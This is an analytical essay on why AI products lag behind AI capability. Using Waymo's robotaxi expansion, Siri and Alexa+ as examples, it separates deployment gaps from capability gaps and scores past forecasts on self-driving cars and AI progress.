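The number of cities Waymo serves is hard to determine. ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) gave 11 on 20 August. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) then put the total at 14 with the addition of Denver, San Diego and Tampa. In mid-September, Loupia's *Waymo débarque à Las Vegas avec ses taxis sans conducteur* (2026) listed Las Vegas as the fifteenth.

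Other counts differ. In *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, Herger (2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas after the three openings. Two weeks later, *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, also by Herger, gave 16, an increase that Las Vegas alone can't explain. Aguilar Prieto's article on the November freeway pause gave 13.

Fifteen is the best-supported number as of mid-September 2026, because it matches a count of the individual launches. Some of the disagreement probably comes from what people count as open, since Waymo usually admits people from a waiting list first. In Dallas, it began doing so in February and had carried nearly 150,000 of them by the time it opened to everyone in August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa didn't open to everyone until 14 October, so a mid-September count of only the places open to everyone would have been 12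 at most.

A city on the list may also have very little service. Waymo started in Las Vegas with a few dozen vehicles, according to KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*. Growth within a city doesn't change the number of cities on the list. Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that Waymo added that coverage in October, in places where it already operated.

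### Cruise, Tesla and Baidu

Cruise ran driverless taxis on many of the same San Francisco streets as Waymo until the accident of October 2023. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money it would take to expand and the growing competition. It moved the technical work to driver assistance for its own cars.

The closure is evidence against the software in Cruise's cars, which had crashed more often than human drivers in Chen and Shladover's tentative comparison. But it is weak evidence about driverless cars in general, because Waymo kept operating in the same city and expanded. With more funding, Cruise might have fixed its problems or might have kept having accidents.

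Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, nearly five years after Waymo opened in Phoenix. By September 2026, Nevada had authorised Tesla and Uber to add several thousand robotaxis, according to Loupia. That same week, KSL described Zoox as the only company that had been charging the public for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas. The number of robotaxis authorised is therefore a poor measure of how many people can ride in one.

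Baidu's Apollo Go has grown to a size similar to Waymo's. Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, a level Waymo had reached that April. A second company can therefore run a large service, but ride counts don't measure how safe its cars are compared with Waymo's.

### What held these products back

At least six things delayed these products, and a better AI model would remove only some of them.

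| Cause | Example | Would better AI help? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Apple's delayed features worked two-thirds to 80% of the time | Yes |
| Access to apps and data | Siri AI can't search apps whose developers haven't connected them | Very little |
| Response time and cost | An early Alexa+ took 30 seconds to play a song | Yes, if it is also fast and cheap |
| Regulation | Waymo needed California's approval to open in San Diego | Only by making approval easier to get |
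| Vehicle supply | Waymo had about 300 of its new, cheaper taxis in August 2026 | No |
| Company choice | Apple abandoned a working version of Siri and started again | No |

It is easy to underestimate how much assistants depend on access to other apps, because a failure looks the same to the user whatever the cause. If a developer hasn't connected its app to Apple's search index, Siri AI can't find a hotel booking in that app, however good its model is. Amazon has a similar problem. In December 2025 it had more than 150 partners, including OpenTable and Uber, but its head of devices, Panos Panay, said it needed more.

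The effect of regulation is clearest in California, where the Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion into San Diego and Sacramento in mid-August 2026. *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) described this as the final approval for San Diego. Rides began there about two weeks later, which suggests that permission was the last obstacle, although Waymo may have timed its preparations to match. Sacramento was approved in the same decision but wasn't among the 15 cities Waymo served in mid-September, so permission can't have been the only obstacle there.

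Vehicles and money probably matter more in a case like that. For years Waymo relied on modified Jaguar I-Pace cars, and it is now adding the Ojai, a cheaper taxi built on a vehicle from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. Las Vegas was the first city where Waymo opened with mostly Ojais. Waymo also needs depots, chargers and staff in a new city before it can earn anything there.

These costs are large. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo brought in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The division contains other ventures, so Waymo's own loss is unclear. The $16 billion that Waymo raised in February would cover losses at that rate for about two years. A company with costs this large can have software ready for 50 cities and still open in only a few at a time.

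These causes also affect one another. Apple could have reduced response time by running everything on its largest servers, but that would have cost more. Waymo could open more cities sooner if it accepted a higher risk of accidents and regulators allowed it. A release date therefore reflects several compromises, and we usually can't attribute a fixed number of months to any one cause.

### A test for a deployment gap

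Checking whether any existing system does the task under the same conditions helps to distinguish a deployment gap from a capability gap. If none does, at least part of the problem is capability; otherwise, the technology exists and people are waiting for something else.

The conditions have to include speed, price and reliability, or the test is too easy to pass. The early Alexa+ could play a song, but it took so long that the listener gave up. A research system that costs $50 per request doesn't show that a free assistant could do the same job.

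| Task and conditions | Does any system do it? | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Answering general questions by voice in 2024 | Yes, ChatGPT's voice mode | Deployment |
| Acting dependably on a phone owner's private data and apps in 2024 | None known | Capability |
| Setting a timer on an Echo in 2025 | Yes, the old Alexa | Not capability |
| Handling freeway construction closures with no driver in November 2026 | None has shown that it can | Capability |
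| Completing customer-service calls in late 2026 | Yes, for about four in five simulated calls | Both |

**Siri in 2024** was behind both in general knowledge and in acting across apps, but only the first was a deployment gap. ChatGPT had been holding spoken conversations since 2023, and in December 2024 Apple itself connected Siri to ChatGPT for questions that Siri couldn't answer. Searching someone's email and then acting in another app was apparently something no company had yet made dependable, since METR's study of July 2025 put the time horizon for operating a computer at only one to two and a half minutes. The task may have been easier inside Apple's own apps, where Siri doesn't have to find and click buttons, but Apple's reported success rate suggests that it was still hard.

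**Timers on Alexa+** give different results on this test depending on whether we apply it to the single request that annoyed somebody or to the whole product that replaced the old Alexa. The old Alexa set timers well on the same speakers, so the technology for timers clearly hadn't reached a limit. But Roose thought in 2025 that no company had solved the problem of making an assistant that sets timers dependably and also holds a free conversation.

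On the evidence so far, freeway construction zones are a capability gap, because Waymo's software kept driving into closed lanes. Supervised systems such as Tesla's don't count here, because a person can take over. Ordinary freeway driving is not a capability gap, since Waymo carried passengers on freeways for months. Someone in Phoenix who lost freeway rides in November therefore faces a deployment gap caused by a capability gap, because Waymo can't offer ordinary freeway rides until its software can handle the rare construction zones along the way.

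**Spoken customer service** has both kinds of gap. The best voice agent solved 82% of the τ-Voice tasks, so a business that uses a much weaker one gives callers worse service than the technology allows. But the best agent still failed 18% of the tasks, and its callers were simulated, so the result doesn't show that a bank could hand over 82% of its real calls now.

The test covers only systems shown in public, and companies may have better ones that they haven't released. "None known" is therefore a weaker result than "yes", but a "yes" requires more than a single good demonstration.

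### More cars or users don't mean more skill

The opposite mistake is to treat a product's growth as proof that its technology has improved. When Amazon opened Alexa+ to every Echo owner in December 2025, the number of people who could use it jumped within days, and that didn't require better models.

In California, Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but gave 3% fewer rides. The share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that the freeway pause may have left them badly spread out. None of these would mean that the cars had become better at driving. Waymo's reports also covered more than three times as many census tracts, 6,298 compared with 1,796, but this increase followed the new permit and doesn't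 show where the taxis went.

To judge the cars' skill, we need rates, such as how often remote staff help a car that has stopped. The commission's data include this rate, but the DMV's new reports don't. Staff helped 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about once every 200 miles. The rate was the same in the second quarter, so the cars didn't become more independent as the fleet grew. Two quarters are far too few to call this a plateau, and the count doesn't show how difficult each problem was.

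Waymo's reported collisions fell from 291 in the second quarter to 201 in the third, counting any contact, however slight. The rate fell from about 10.3 to 6.0 per million miles, and by 29% per ride. Chance can't explain a per-mile drop that large, but the software may not be the only reason for it, since empty cars may drive on quieter streets or have fewer passengers opening doors into traffic. Together, the two rates give a mixed picture of the half-year that the growth in miles alone would not show.

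Expansion can still be evidence of skill when a new place is harder to drive in than the old ones. Denver is the best example among Waymo's recent launches because it gets regular snow. Normal service through a Denver winter would show that the cars can handle snow, which service in another sunny city wouldn't. If Waymo parks its Denver cars whenever it snows, it will be serving one more city in much the same conditions as before.

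### Do organisations set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than the speed of technical progress will. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, "despite their being safer than humans", as an example of how attachment to the status quo can hold back a useful technology.

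*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 paper by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that adoption lags well behind invention, and that safety is a major reason for the delay. On this account, we should expect a powerful new technology to launch slowly, so slow launches aren't evidence that it has stopped improving.

Much of the launch record fits this explanation. Robotaxi service in San Diego had to wait for a regulator, iPhone owners in Europe had to wait for Apple and the EU, and developers still have to connect their apps to Siri AI. Waymo's crash record on city streets also supports the claim about safety, at least for Waymo. Cruise showed that the claim doesn't hold for every company, and Waymo's record on city streets doesn't show that it holds on every road.

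The natural reply is that reliability is itself a capability. People want a system that completes a task nearly every time, and one that succeeds three times in four can't do that job. Apple held back its new Siri despite heavy pressure to release it, and Waymo had to stop freeway rides that it was eager to offer. Both companies were ready before their software was. Calling these delays organisational hides a real technical shortfall and makes the gap between what AI can do and what its uses require look smaller than it is.

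The reply is right about those cases, and it shows that a delay "for safety" can have two causes. The institution may be slow, as when a hospital or transport regulator takes three years to read a good safety study, or the product may have a fault, as when a regulator refuses a car because it drives into construction zones. Making the institution work better would remove only the first kind of delay.

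Still, organisations affect how quickly reliability improves. Waymo learned that its construction-zone fix was incomplete by driving on real freeways, which required a permit, a fleet and people to review the failures. Amazon could learn how families interrupt a kitchen assistant only after putting it in kitchens. A company that can't release an unreliable product may therefore struggle to get the experience it needs to make the product reliable. Waiting lists, optional betas and test drives with a specialist behind the wheel let companies gather that experience before a full release, but they are also part of why the public waits.

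The disagreement over what causes delays is easiest to settle case by case, by asking what would happen if everyone whose approval is needed gave it. A robotaxi service in Sacramento would still need cars and depots, but no one has shown that it would need a new discovery in AI. Waymo's cars could immediately resume carrying passengers on California's freeways, but they might still drive into closed lanes.

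## How past forecasts fared, and what self-driving's delay implies

Much of the case that AI has stalled rests on missed deadlines. A missed deadline shows that the forecaster was too optimistic, but a technology can miss every deadline and still improve each year. To score a forecast fairly, we need to know its wording, its date and what existed at the deadline, and we have to judge optimists and sceptics by the same rule.

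### Musk, Ford and the other optimists

On 21 December 2015, Elon Musk told Fortune, "I think we will have complete autonomy in approximately two years." According to Korosec (2015), *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, Musk meant the top level of the federal scale of the time, at which the car handles an entire trip. He added that the car had to be less likely to crash than a person. He expected regulatory approval to take at least another year, so a lack of approval alone would not make his forecast wrong.

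It fails because the technology wasn't ready. In spring 2022, more than four years after the deadline, volunteers using Tesla's software still recorded a critical takeover about every 128 miles. Even Tesla's first robotaxis, in June 2025, had an employee in the front passenger seat.

Musk named the obstacle in the same interview. "Demoware is easy; production software is hard," he said, because production software has to work on millions of different roads in every kind of weather. But he thought thousands of people could solve this in two years.

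Ford made a more specific forecast on 16 August 2016, when it said that it planned to put large numbers of Level 4 cars into commercial service in 2021. According to Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016), the car would carry ride-hailing passengers and have no steering wheel or pedals.

By July 2021 the plan had shrunk. NBC Chicago reported that Ford, Lyft and the software developer Argo AI would start rides in Miami by the end of the year, with safety drivers. The fleet would have fewer than 100 cars at first, all with steering wheels and pedals, according to Input. Ford's forecast was therefore wrong about volume, driverless operation and the design of the car. In October 2022 Ford stopped backing Argo, which shut down (Fortune, 2022). Ford then called broad Level 4 deployment "perhaps the toughest technical problem of our time",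 according to The Robot Report.

Other executives' forecasts were no more accurate. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a set of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every January since. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also scores 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that he collected from executives in 2017. By his count, none of the 18 with deadlines up to 2025 has come true even now.

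One date did hold up, although it was only a hope. Korosec mentioned that Google wanted to commercialise its driverless car by 2020, and Waymo opened a tiny service to the public in Phoenix that year.

### The sceptics, by the same rule

Driverless cars were closer in 2021 than they had been a decade earlier, although Ford's shrinking plan made that easy to doubt. Input's article noted that Waymo was carrying passengers in Arizona in entirely driverless cars, though only a few people in a small area. In 2015, Google had still been testing a prototype. Vanian's 2021 description of the technology as "still in its infancy" was more careful than the view that it had made no progress, and has proved more accurate.

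Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said in 2022 that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale" were "a long way off". He gave no date, so nobody can score the forecast strictly. Four years later, it looks increasingly wrong about scale, because Waymo gives roughly half a million rides a week. It looks right about profit, because the Alphabet division that includes Waymo still loses about $2 billion a quarter.

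Brooks warned in January 2024 that another AI winter might be "just around the corner" (Los Angeles Times, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, 2024). An AI winter is a period when disappointed governments and businesses cut their spending on AI. None has come in the nearly three years since. That doesn't prove the warning wrong, because Brooks said only that a winter might be near, but this hedge also makes the warning much less useful.

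His dated predictions are better because he wrote most of them as "no earlier than" a given year. How they score depends on whether a taxi counts as driverless if remote staff sometimes help it.

| Brooks's 2018 prediction | No earlier than | If remote help is allowed | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops | 2021 | Narrow miss, if Waymo's small Phoenix service of 2020 counts | Correct |
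| Services over larger areas in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Correct | Correct |
| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Probably correct | Almost certainly correct |
| A service in one major US city with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | 2032 | Wrong by about eight years | Correct so far |

Brooks admits that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" a service he didn't expect before 2032. He marks his prediction as "hemming and hawing" instead of wrong, because companies had promised cars that needed no human help. He has a point about the promises, but he also wrote that cars were believed to need help every few miles. California's later data show that staff helped a stopped Waymo about once every 200 miles.

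In mid-2026, Brooks relaxed his definition for the 50-city prediction to include services with remote operators, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. If he applied the same definition to the whole table, the 2032 prediction would be clearly wrong.

Brooks also declared the 50-city prediction correct 18 months early, reasoning that Waymo would have to go from ten cities to 50 in 2027. Waymo had already reached about 15 by mid-September, up from five at the start of the year. If it keeps adding cities at the same monthly rate, it will have about 33 at the end of 2027. If it keeps tripling every eight or nine months, it will pass 50 in summer 2027. Brooks called it too soon, but he will probably still be right, because the need for cars, depots and permits makes a second tripling much harder than the first.

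"No earlier than" predictions are also easier to get right than "by" predictions. Someone who said in 2018 that nothing would happen before 2100 would have been right about everything that still hasn't happened. Brooks deserves more credit for the predictions that also had a latest date. One was that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, which he now thinks was too optimistic.

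He predicted that the field would agree on a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling that prediction. They are a big thing, but they are still deep learning, built from the same kind of many-layered network, so a strict scorer would leave the prediction open until the end of 2027.

### One forecast under four definitions

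Musk had been more cautious before 2015. Korosec reported that 15 months before the interview, Musk had said the technology for a fully autonomous car would be ready in five or six years, or by about autumn 2020.

| What counts as success | When it happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Any driverless taxi service open to the public | 2020, Waymo in Phoenix | About right |
| A Tesla taxi with nobody in the driver's seat | June 2025, with an employee beside it | Nearly five years late |
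| A taxi service that never needs remote staff | Not yet | At least six years late |
| A car that can drive anywhere a human can | Not yet | At least six years late |

The forecast that Musk abandoned as too slow was good by the first definition, at least for the industry, but by the last it was as bad as most of the other forecasts. Both definitions are reasonable, since the first suits a passenger in Phoenix who only wants a ride across town and the last suits someone deciding whether to sell their car.

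Switching between these two standards is dishonest. An optimist can promise a car that drives anywhere, then claim success when a driverless taxi service opens in one suburb. A sceptic can say that driverless taxis won't work and, once they do, object that they can't drive over a snowy mountain pass.

### The slowdown claims of November 2024 and August 2025

Twice in recent years, a disappointing model led people to say that AI in general had slowed down.

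In November 2024, the evidence of a slowdown came mostly from leaks. *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024) described reports that OpenAI's unreleased Orion model had failed to meet expectations. NDTV carried a report that Google's next Gemini was also falling short of internal expectations, that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late, and that companies were struggling to find new high-quality training data. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the field, told Booth, "Now it seems like we are stuck."

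These reports compared the new models with the very high hopes of people inside the companies. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI had the impression that staff expected AI to be writing PhD theses already. He also pointed out that only 19 months had passed since GPT-4, which had arrived 33 months after GPT-3, so it was too early to call the gap unusual.

Evidence from the following year went against the broad claim of a slowdown. The best models have gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Epoch AI dates the start of the faster trend to April 2024, seven months before the stories about a slowdown.

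Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had made a narrower claim that held up better. He had said that the gains from making models bigger had plateaued. Models without reasoning gained only six points a year on the same index, which fits his claim. But companies were moving their effort to reasoning by then, so this isn't a clean test of what bigger models alone could have done.

The second round followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Cal Newport's New Yorker article *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* argued that companies had turned from building bigger models to refining existing ones, and that the gains had become narrow. One reviewer found GPT-5 better than older models at making a chess game with Pokémon pieces but worse at designing a birthday invitation. Newport also cited an Apple paper in which reasoning models' performance fell to zero once puzzles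 became complex enough.

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* objected that critics were comparing GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. This is a strong objection, because frequent releases make each step look small. On METR's software tasks, the time horizon rose about 60-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but people who had used the models in between saw the gain as a series of smaller steps.

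Programmers noticed a change three months later, in November 2025, which Willison (2026) calls the "inflection point when coding agents got really good". A year later, the best models could finish week-long programming tasks, compared with a few hours for GPT-5. Newport was right to expect dramatic changes in programming, but his prediction of "steady but gradual advances" was much too low for software. The prediction looks better for ordinary office work, where even the best models fell short in Epoch AI's trial.

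Newport's article also contains two market-size forecasts that can't be scored, because neither includes a year or specifies whether chips and data centres count. The analyst Ed Zitron called generative AI "a fifty-billion-dollar market, not a trillion-dollar market", and Marcus allowed for perhaps a hundred billion.

Opinion changed far more than the technology did. According to 80,000 Hours, the first reasoning models led many people to expect human-level AI soon. They turned sceptical in the second half of 2025 and swung back in early 2026, while the models got slightly more useful every month. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka (2025) saw "no sign of progress saturating or slowing down" that year.

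### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, makes a more serious argument for expecting slow progress. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that reliability is a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, and the next steps are 99%, 99.9% and so on. He thinks each step takes about the same amount of work. But each removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures, so the next improvement is harder to see.

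The wait between a demonstration and a product then depends on two numbers:

wait = (nines the product needs − nines the demonstration has) × time per nine

Karpathy thought his team had gained two or three nines in about five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. A demonstration car that completes 90% of ten-mile drives without a serious mistake has one nine. Patel put the human rate at about one mistake every 400,000 miles, which is one in 40,000 such drives, or 4.6 nines. The car would need another 3.6 nines to match that, which would take six to nine years at Karpathy's pace.

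That is close to what happened at Waymo. Karpathy remembers a perfect Waymo ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, six years before the public service opened in Phoenix, and he thought then that the technology was very close. But one perfect ride is weak evidence, since a car that fails on half its drives will still give a perfect ride half the time.

The claim that every nine takes the same amount of work is only a rule of thumb. In the volunteer tracker, Tesla's distance between critical takeovers rose from 128 to 1,950 miles in a little over four years, a gain of 1.2 nines, or one every three and a half years. Later nines may take more work, or the tracker may measure something different from what Karpathy had in mind.

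### Does the argument carry over to other AI?

Karpathy uses self-driving as a guide to how AI in general will spread. Most of the replies are, in effect, that other tasks need fewer nines of reliability or that each nine takes less time.

**Software can often check its work and try again.** If a coding agent gets a task right 90% of the time and automatic tests catch every mistake, three independent attempts will all fail only once in 1,000 times (0.1³). Retrying therefore raises the success rate from 90% to 99.9% without a better model. A car can't retry a junction this way once it has driven into a closed lane.

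Retrying helps less when the failures aren't independent. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the METR tasks near its horizon, and a fourth attempt wouldn't have helped with most of those. And if the checker accepts one in ten wrong results, about 1.1% of the accepted results will be wrong however often the agent retries.

Many mistakes do little harm. An assistant that gets 99.9% of commands right would fail someone who gives it ten commands a day about once every 100 days, which most people would put up with for timers and music. Karpathy accepts that mistakes do little harm in casual programming. But he points out that a mistake in serious software can expose millions of people's personal data, and he considers the possible damage almost unbounded. Patel added that an AI writing code all day would reach its equivalent of seven years of human driving much sooner than seven years.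 The comparison with driving seems fair for serious software.

**Some fields improve faster.** METR's curve gives a rough idea of how much. With β at 0.6, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by about 1.8 (e^0.6). Cutting failures tenfold then takes nearly four doublings, or about 15 months at the recent pace for programming. That is faster than Karpathy's 20 to 30 months, but adding three nines of reliability would still take almost four years. Nobody has checked whether the curve holds at that level, and the companies' internal figures suggest slower progress on real work.

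**New products can build on what existing models already do.** Patel suggested that self-driving took so long partly because engineers had to build basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have. Karpathy doubted how much work this would save. The evidence from assistants supports both views. OpenAI's voice agents handled customer-service calls much better once a strong text model did the reasoning, so ability gained elsewhere did carry over. But Amazon also started with capable language models, and it spent years getting them to play songs and set timers acceptably.

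**Copies of software cost very little.** Karpathy largely conceded this point, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". Amazon could offer Alexa+ to every Echo owner within days, while Waymo needs another car for every few passengers. Low copying costs shorten the wait between a product becoming reliable enough and reaching its users, but they don't help make it reliable.

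The analogy therefore holds best for tasks where one failure does serious harm, nobody can undo it, and no easy check can catch it first. Driving meets all three conditions. So do some assistant tasks, such as sending money or giving medical advice to someone who won't check it. The analogy is much weaker for drafting a letter that the user will read before sending, or for writing code that has good tests.

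Even where the march of nines holds, it explains only delay, and it assumes that progress continues. A project that is still adding nines can look the same from outside as one that has stalled, because neither has anything to sell yet. In 2019, neither Waymo nor Ford's partner Argo had a driverless service open to the public. Waymo opened one the next year, and Argo closed in 2022.
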